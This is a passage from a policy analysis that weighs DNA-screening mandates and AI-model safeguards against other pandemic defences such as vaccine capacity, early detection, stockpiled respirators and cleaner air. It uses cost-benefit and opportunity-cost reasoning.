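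Foreign developers of open-weight models are harder to regulate. A company abroad that gives its model away may earn too little revenue to fall under New York's law or California's duty to publish a framework, however capable the model is. California's duty to report incidents and the EU's heavier duties could still apply, because they depend on computing thresholds rather than revenue. But fines are hard to collect from a company with no local business, and once the weights are public, other people can host them anywhere. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the best open models were only six to twelve months behind the closed ones in 2025. Safeguards on closed models may therefore delay dangerous help by months rather than prevent it.

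For developers who release weights, a law should concentrate on testing before release and filtering the training data, the two safeguards that can still make a difference. Both are cheap enough for a foreign company to adopt without much pressure, and governments could share the tests and filters freely. Some developers will ignore these safeguards anyway. An attacker who uses one of their models still has to obtain the biological material, so DNA screening is worth more when controls on open models are weaker.

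## Opportunity cost: what else the same money and effort could buy

A cheap, effective safeguard can still be the wrong next step if the same resources would achieve more elsewhere. Its opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the money, staff and time it uses. The relevant comparison is between uses of the next pound, the next official or the next hour of a legislature's time, because a programme that does a lot of good on average may achieve little more by expanding.

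Suppose, with invented figures, that sampling sewage from aircraft at six airports returns £10 for every £1 spent. Adding six more airports would double the cost but return only £1.50 per extra £1, because they would mostly detect the same outbreaks. A government that already covers the first six should instead choose DNA screening, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience estimated would return £3.50 per £1 in Britain. The enlarged airport programme would return £5.75 per £1 on average, but that average includes the return on the first six airports, which the government would get anyway.

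Opportunity cost lies behind four separate objections to safeguards on DNA and AI:

- Public money could buy better defences.
- Restrictions delay medicines and vaccines.
- Legislators and officials can attend to only a few things at once.
- Slowing AI or biology also slows the defences that they produce.

### What public money could buy instead

The main alternatives are faster vaccines, early detection, stockpiled respirators and cleaner indoor air. Unlike screening, all of them help against natural pandemics as well as accidents and attacks. None puts a duty on AI developers or DNA suppliers.

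| Defence | Estimated cost | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine production capacity for the whole world | $60 billion, then $5 billion a year | Governments |
| Early detection by sequencing in the US | Up to $100 million a year | The federal government |
| Respirators for 30–58 million US workers | $0.5–2.9 billion | The government or employers |
| Cleaner air in US public buildings | $120–420 billion | The government or building owners |
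| For comparison, a DNA screening mandate in the EU | €660 million a year | Mostly suppliers and researchers |

### Faster vaccines

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) estimates that pandemics will cost the world an average of $712 billion a year in deaths, lost output and lost schooling. A programme could build vaccine factories and secure supplies in advance, so that the world could produce enough vaccine for 70% of its population within six months. The paper estimates that this would bring a net gain of more than $500 billion over waiting until a pandemic starts.

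At their discount rate of 4% a year, spending $5 billion a year for ever is equivalent to spending $125 billion today, which brings the cost of the whole programme to about $185 billion. A net gain of $500 billion would then be a total return of roughly $3.70 for every $1 spent, ignoring the emergency spending that the programme would replace.

That is close to the £3.50 for British screening and below the €6.20 for RAND's European mandate, but the studies value pandemics too differently for these ratios to rank the policies. RAND's inputs imply that human-caused pandemics alone cost the EU about €200 billion in an average year. The EU has about a sixth of the world economy, and a sixth of Glennerster and colleagues' annual total is only about $120 billion, for pandemics of every kind. They project from epidemics since 1600, assume that no pandemic will be deadlier than the 1918 flu, and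 value each life at $1.3 million, a world average that is low for Europe. Valuing pandemics the same way throughout would make vaccine capacity look better relative to screening.

The funding gap at CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development, is a more direct example of what additional money could buy. CEPI aims to be able to produce a vaccine against a new pandemic virus in as little as 100 days. According to *Invest in innovations*, CEPI's plan for the five years from 2027 costs $3.6 billion, of which it has $1.1 billion. Filling the $2.5 billion gap would take $500 million a year, which would pay for itself if it reduced the world's expected pandemic losses by 0.07%.

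Companies won't fill such gaps by themselves. Glennerster, Che and colleagues report in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* that a course of COVID-19 vaccine cost less than $60 in 2022 but had an estimated value to society of $6,200. They think rich countries would gain enough from vaccine research to justify paying for all of it, even though other countries would benefit for free.

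### Early detection

Lucera (2026), CEPI's director of strategy, points out in *From pandemic to preparedness* that the 100 days begin only once someone has detected and characterised the threat. Routine tests look for particular known pathogens and can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for.

IFP has proposed a US system to detect new pathogens that would cost up to $100 million a year. It would spend $44 million on nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports, $10 million on aircraft wastewater at six airports, and $26 million on samples from patients who test negative for known infections. In IFP's simulations, the swabs detected a new respiratory pathogen before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it, and the wastewater testing did so before 0.04% had.

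City sewage gives a later warning because it contains so little of any one virus. *Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System*, a post about the Nucleic Acid Observatory's sequencing project, estimates that three very large sequencing runs a week would typically flag a flu-like virus before about 2% of local people had caught it. If infections double every three days, an outbreak takes about three weeks to grow from 0.015% to 2%. The comparison is rough because travellers are not typical of the population.

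If the United States bears a quarter of the world's pandemic losses, in line with its share of the world economy, the system would cover its cost by reducing US losses by about 0.06%. That is a small reduction, but an alarm reduces losses only if officials act on it, and the $100 million doesn't pay for the response.

### Stockpiled respirators

Nurses, power-station staff and food suppliers have to keep working while they wait for a vaccine. FAS's *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* calculates that the disposable masks in the US national stockpile in 2022 would have lasted the country's 50 million essential workers about ten days. It recommends reusable rubber half-masks, which protect better than disposables, cost $20–40 each and take up 1.5% of the storage space. The facepiece often keeps for ten years, but the filters need replacing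 after five.

Estimates of the total cost of reusable respirators vary with the price and the number of workers covered. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus et al., 2024) suggests starting with 200,000 for hospital staff at about $10 million, or $50 each. It cites a recommendation of 58 million for the whole essential workforce, which would cost $2.9 billion at that price. *The Four Pillars*, an essay on defences against engineered pandemics, puts 30 million respirators at under $500 million, or less than $17 each. The essay gives a current price of $20–80, so its estimate depends on prices falling.

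A $50 respirator that lasts ten years is probably a good buy. Glennerster and colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 at about 1%, so the respirator has roughly a one in ten chance of being used, and must then prevent $500 of harm to justify its price. FAS reports that one infected employee can cost an employer $340 a day, so preventing a day and a half of absence would be enough. At the lowest pandemic risk FAS cites, 4% over 20 years, the respirator would have to prevent about a week of absence. These estimates leave out the cost of new filters, storage and delivery, as well as the benefit of any deaths the respirator might prevent.

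They also assume that people wear it. About half of the health workers in a large 2021 survey preferred reusable respirators to disposable ones, and their most common complaint was difficulty communicating.

Requiring employers to keep respirators would also burden industry, though it would affect different companies. FAS wants operators of critical infrastructure that take federal preparedness money to keep one respirator per critical worker, and a workplace safety rule to cover the rest. It estimates an annual cost of $3 per worker, so employers of 50 million people would pay $150 million a year. Hospitals and power companies might reasonably ask why this duty is more acceptable than one on DNA suppliers.

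### Cleaner air

Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light reduce the amount of live virus in indoor air. Rethink Priorities' *Air Safety to Combat Global Catastrophic Biorisks* considers conventional ultraviolet light more cost-effective than other ways of cleaning air, but it has to stay inside ducts or above people's heads. Far-UVC light has a shorter wavelength and can shine on an occupied room, so it may also reduce transmission by surfaces and close contact. Rethink Priorities judged far-UVC too expensive for mass use but saw ways the price could fall.

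Cost figures for far-UVC light need careful reading. *Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped*, a critical forum post, quotes an estimate that changing the air once an hour costs $14.44 with ultraviolet light and $135.91 with ventilation. A commenter objects that the figures mean little because the estimate gives no room size. The commenter also points out that the post's $120–420 billion estimate covers public buildings, not all US buildings as the post states, and guesses that public buildings might account for less than 10% of transmission.

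Even $120 billion would pay for IFP's detection system for 1,200 years, so biodefence alone is unlikely to justify cleaning the air everywhere. But cleaner air would also prevent colds and flu every winter, and health and building budgets could share the cost. Research on emergency measures would cost much less. *The Four Pillars* estimates that research costing $5–10 million a year might show whether ordinary people could turn a building into a clean shelter within two weeks.

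No single defence works against every outbreak. RAND has described a fast outbreak that outpaces vaccines and drugs, a silent one that infects much of the population before anyone looks ill, and one whose pathogen persists in the environment. Blocking a DNA order could prevent any of these outbreaks if an attacker was behind it. This is a good reason to fund some DNA screening alongside the other defences, since each extra dollar spent on any one defence buys less as its most useful work gets done.

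### When the options compete for money

Dropping a screening mandate would free little public money for other uses. In RAND's model, public authorities would pay about €18 million a year, enough to buy about 360,000 respirators at $50 each for a region of 450 million people. Suppliers and researchers would pay the other €642 million. The government couldn't redirect that money to vaccines without a new tax, and nobody is proposing one.

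Economists would still count the €642 million as a cost, because it uses up people's work whoever pays. Some of it also comes indirectly from public money, since research grants pay for much of the DNA that laboratories buy. But most of it would otherwise go to other activities at biotechnology companies and laboratories, not to a national stockpile.

The options compete within a public budget. H.R. 3029, the House bill on screening standards, would take its $5 million a year from money already authorised for NIST's laboratories, so any gain has to outweigh the other measurement work NIST would give up. The options may also compete for specialists, because the field has few people to spare and someone who can test DNA screening software could probably help build a detection system instead.

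Private investors have put some money into biodefence, but not enough to fund it on their own. The essay *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* lists recent investments of $30 million in the biosecurity software company Valthos, $15 million in Red Queen Bio, which designs treatments against bioterrorism, and $4 million in the screening company Aclid. It identifies no business model for such companies beyond selling to government agencies.

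### Buying time until the defences are ready

IFP sees screening as a way to gain time for these other defences, and a short calculation gives a rough idea of how much.

Let r be the harm expected from attacks each year, T the number of years until the defences are ready, and q the share of the risk that a safeguard removes. The expected harm before the defences are ready is r × T without the safeguard and (1 − q) × r × T with it, so the safeguard prevents q × r × T of harm. If the defences end the risk completely, having them ready q × T years sooner would prevent the same amount.

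RAND estimates that a screening mandate would stop 35% of attacks that would have used DNA ordered in the EU. If the same share were stopped worldwide and defences were five years away, screening would be worth as much as having those defences 1.75 years sooner. Applying the 35% worldwide assumes that all the main producing countries pass similar laws that work equally well.

The defences would also help against accidents and natural pandemics, which the calculation so far leaves out. Suppose the yearly chance of a large pandemic is 1% from natural causes and 1% from human ones, and half of the human-caused risk comes from attacks. Attacks are then a quarter of the total risk, and a safeguard that stops 35% of them removes about 9% of that total. The table shows the calculation with and without accidents and natural pandemics. All its figures are illustrative.

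| Years until the defences are ready | Value of screening if only attacks count | Value if all pandemics count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 years | 2 months |
| 5 | 1.75 years | 5 months |
| 15 | 5.25 years | 16 months |

An EU mandate acting alone would gain far less than 1.75 years. RAND's figures imply that it would cut the yearly risk of a human-caused pandemic by 1.5%, from 1% to about 0.985%. Over five years, that would gain about four weeks, which is still a good return on the mandate's cost.

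Screening is also worth less if the risk is growing, because the years just before the defences arrive are then the most dangerous. If the risk from attacks rises steadily from 1 unit in the first year to 5 units in the fifth, the total is 15 units and screening prevents 35% of it, or 5.25 units. Having the defences a year sooner would avoid the 5 units in the final year. Screening would therefore be worth just over one year of earlier defences, compared with 1.75 years if the risk were constant.

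Screening compares better if the defences are imperfect. If vaccines and respirators removed only half of the risk from attacks, bringing them forward by a year would save half as much, so five years of screening would be worth as much as having them 3.5 years earlier. Screening would also keep reducing the remaining risk once they were in place.

Estimates of when the defences could be in place differ widely. *The Four Pillars* argues that, with a concerted effort, respirators, protected buildings and detection could be widespread by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. That deadline is now about a year away. IFP expects deployment to take years even if AI speeds up the research, because regulators have to approve new products and people have to accept them. The longer timetable seems more likely, particularly for vaccines, and a longer wait makes screening more valuable.

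If governments treat screening as a reason to postpone buying respirators, T grows, and the extra years of risk could cancel the benefit of screening.

### Delays to medicines and vaccines

A safeguard that gets in the way of vaccine research could lengthen the wait that it is meant to make safer. Suppose that it cuts the total yearly risk by a share q but slows work on the defences by a share d, so that five years of work takes 5 ÷ (1 − d) years. The expected harm before the defences are ready changes by a factor of

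(1 − q) ÷ (1 − d)

This is less than 1 only if q is larger than d. The safeguard is therefore worth having if it cuts risk by a larger percentage than it slows the defences, however far away those defences are.

On average figures, the benefit of screening easily outweighs the delay it might cause to work on defences. RAND expects a mandate to reduce research orders by 0.6%. If work on defences slowed by the same amount, a five-year programme would take 11 days longer. Worldwide screening would be worth as much as having those defences five months sooner, even when all pandemics are counted.

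The average may be misleading, because laboratories that develop vaccines against dangerous viruses place many of the orders that suppliers flag. If these laboratories lost ten times as much work as others, the slowdown would be 6%, close to the 9% reduction in risk. On the same assumption, an EU mandate acting alone would slow the world's vaccine work by about 1%, if Europe does a sixth of it, which is more than the 0.7% by which it would cut the total risk from all pandemics. The tenfold figure is invented, but it shows why quick decisions for vaccine laboratories matter more than the average cost of an order.

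Delay is most expensive during a pandemic. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that expanding COVID-19 vaccine production three months sooner would have been worth $1.3 trillion, or about $14 billion a day. In the first weeks of an outbreak, laboratories around the world will order DNA from the same new pathogen, and suppliers may flag many of those orders. Most reviews would not delay the whole vaccine effort, but a review that delayed a leading vaccine by two days could cost more than decades of screening. Governments could avoid this by approving vaccine laboratories in advance and giving suppliers an emergency procedure for those laboratories' orders.

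### Slowing the technology that produces the defences

AI could help defenders as well as attackers. Edward You, who represented the FBI when US officials drew up the 2010 screening guidance, argues in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that people should pay at least as much attention to AI's biosecurity solutions as to its threats. For example, the sequencing machines in IFP's detection system would produce billions of fragments a day, and AI would pick out the few that deserve a human expert's attention.

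The rule that q must exceed d applies here too, although neither number is well known. If the strongest AI model lets vaccine designers work 20% faster, and a broad filter stops half of them from using it, their work as a whole slows by about 8%. The filter is then worthwhile only if it cuts total pandemic risk by more than that. If verified access leaves only one designer in 20 without the model, the slowdown is less than 1%. Testing models before release and reporting serious incidents should slow researchers even less.

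This probably overstates the harm from filters, because design is only part of the work. If approval, manufacturing and distribution take most of the time, an 8% slowdown in design delays the finished vaccine by much less than 8%. Those steps would also limit how much AI can speed up defences.

A general slowdown in AI would delay both the help that attackers get and the defences against them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which would have arrived first. The case for the lighter safeguards doesn't depend on that order, because they aim to keep dangerous help from attackers while leaving most research alone.

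### Limited political attention

Congress can pass only so many biosecurity laws, and a bill on DNA screening could take the place of one on vaccines or stockpiles. There is some direct competition because the House bill on DNA synthesis security is before the Energy and Commerce Committee, which would also handle changes to the main US preparedness law. Sponsors announced a separate preparedness bill on 24 November 2026 (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2026). Both bills will probably have to start again in the next Congress.

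Nobody has measured how much one biosecurity bill crowds out another. A low-burden policy should need relatively little of Congress's attention, because fewer companies fight it. Congress could also put screening and preparedness in one bill, which would use less committee time, but a dispute over either part could then block both.

The more worrying possibility is that politicians pass a screening law and regard biological weapons as dealt with. They could point to the law as an easy achievement while the stockpiles remained empty. A statutory review could help by requiring ministers or officials to report progress on vaccines, detection and respirators alongside screening.

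A mandate has one political advantage over public spending, because suppliers have to keep screening until someone repeals the law, while stockpiles need money every year. FAS notes that many states have begun disposing of the protective equipment they bought in 2020 as it expires and storing it seems less urgent. Screening still depends partly on regular funding, which NIST needs to keep its standards and tests up to date.

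### Funding NIST and its AI centre

Funding the public bodies that make safeguards work is the proposal that best fits low-burden biodefence. CSIS puts funding for NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) first among its recommendations for a high-return, low-cost policy. NIST would develop screening standards and test data, while CAISI would test advanced AI models, including biological ones. CSIS wants to test only the most powerful biological models, and it wants new security measures to burden companies no more than existing ones do.

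When CSIS made its case, the administration had proposed cutting NIST's fiscal 2026 budget by $325 million, or nearly 30%, and eliminating almost 500 full-time jobs. CSIS warned that this would undermine work that the administration's own AI plan depended on.

The case has become stronger since NSTM-6, because suppliers can't qualify until NIST has written standards and verified software. RAND's average figures put the net benefit of a European funding condition at €780 million a year, or €65 million a month. If the American condition is worth about as much, spending an extra $10 million to avoid one month's delay would return more than six times its cost. On pessimistic assumptions about risk and harm, the condition loses money, so delaying it would cost nothing.

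CSIS doesn't compare the cost of restoring NIST's biosecurity work with other public spending, but it lists much larger cuts proposed in the same budget. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would lose $3.6 billion, and ASPR, the US preparedness agency, would lose $240 million. The CDC cut would have paid for IFP's detection system for 36 years. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* adds a proposed cut of $361 million at BARDA, which funds the development of vaccines and drugs for emergencies. Restoring NIST's work would take only a small part of any of these sums, so the government wouldn't have to choose between that and reversing the other cuts.

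### Changing what existing money can buy

Some improvements need no new money. Jacob Swett and Aman Patel of the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity propose one in rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*. Project BioShield, a US programme, spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on treatments and vaccines, but the law restricts it to threats for which the Department of Homeland Security has issued a formal determination. Swett and Patel consider the list of these threats outdated and slow to change, and want Congress to remove the restriction.

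They also object to a bias towards drugs and vaccines, many of which work against only one pathogen. Air filters, far-UVC light and better respirators don't clearly belong to any part of the federal research portfolio. They want ASPR to survey such technologies regularly and identify where its partner agencies should invest.

The reform looks sensible, because money tied to an old list may achieve less than the same money spent on a defence against many pathogens. However, a company that makes a drug against a rare threat may have no customer except the government, and a fixed list gives it some confidence of a sale. Congress could keep existing purchase commitments and apply the reform only to future money. Swett and Patel's organisation promotes the technologies that would benefit, so ASPR should compare them openly with drugs and vaccines before moving large sums.

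CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that several agencies want more money as well as more freedom. Because agencies nearly always want more, estimates of what the next dollar would buy are more useful than the totals they request.

### One strategy or two

American policy treats natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks as one problem. Nabi (2026) argues in *Biodefense Blind Spot* that this no longer works, because an attacker could use AI to design a pathogen that escapes detection and defeats existing drugs. He notes that the CDC spends more than $500 million on genomic surveillance that looks for variants of known pathogens, and that the 2022 national strategy contains nothing on tracing an attack to its source. He wants clearer responsibility for deliberate threats and more money for CAISI.

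Nabi is right about prevention. Natural outbreaks involve no DNA orders or other purchases to trace, so monitoring orders and identifying attackers need their own staff, money and legal powers. Pandemic agencies have little reason to prioritize this work.

The argument is much weaker for outbreak response. Respirators and clean air work against engineered viruses much as they do against natural ones, and metagenomic sequencing can detect pathogens that are not on any watch list. Separate stockpiles or detection networks for attacks and natural outbreaks would waste money, and those reserved for attacks might go unused for decades.

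Nabi contrasts about $20 billion of pandemic spending in 2024 with a proposed 35% cut to CAISI's budget. Paying for CAISI's work would take very little of that $20 billion. Nabi supports the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's recommendation that NIST's work on AI safety receive at least $8–10 million a year, and $10 million is 0.05% of $20 billion. The contrast doesn't show that pandemic spending is too high, since vaccines cost far more to develop than AI models cost to test.
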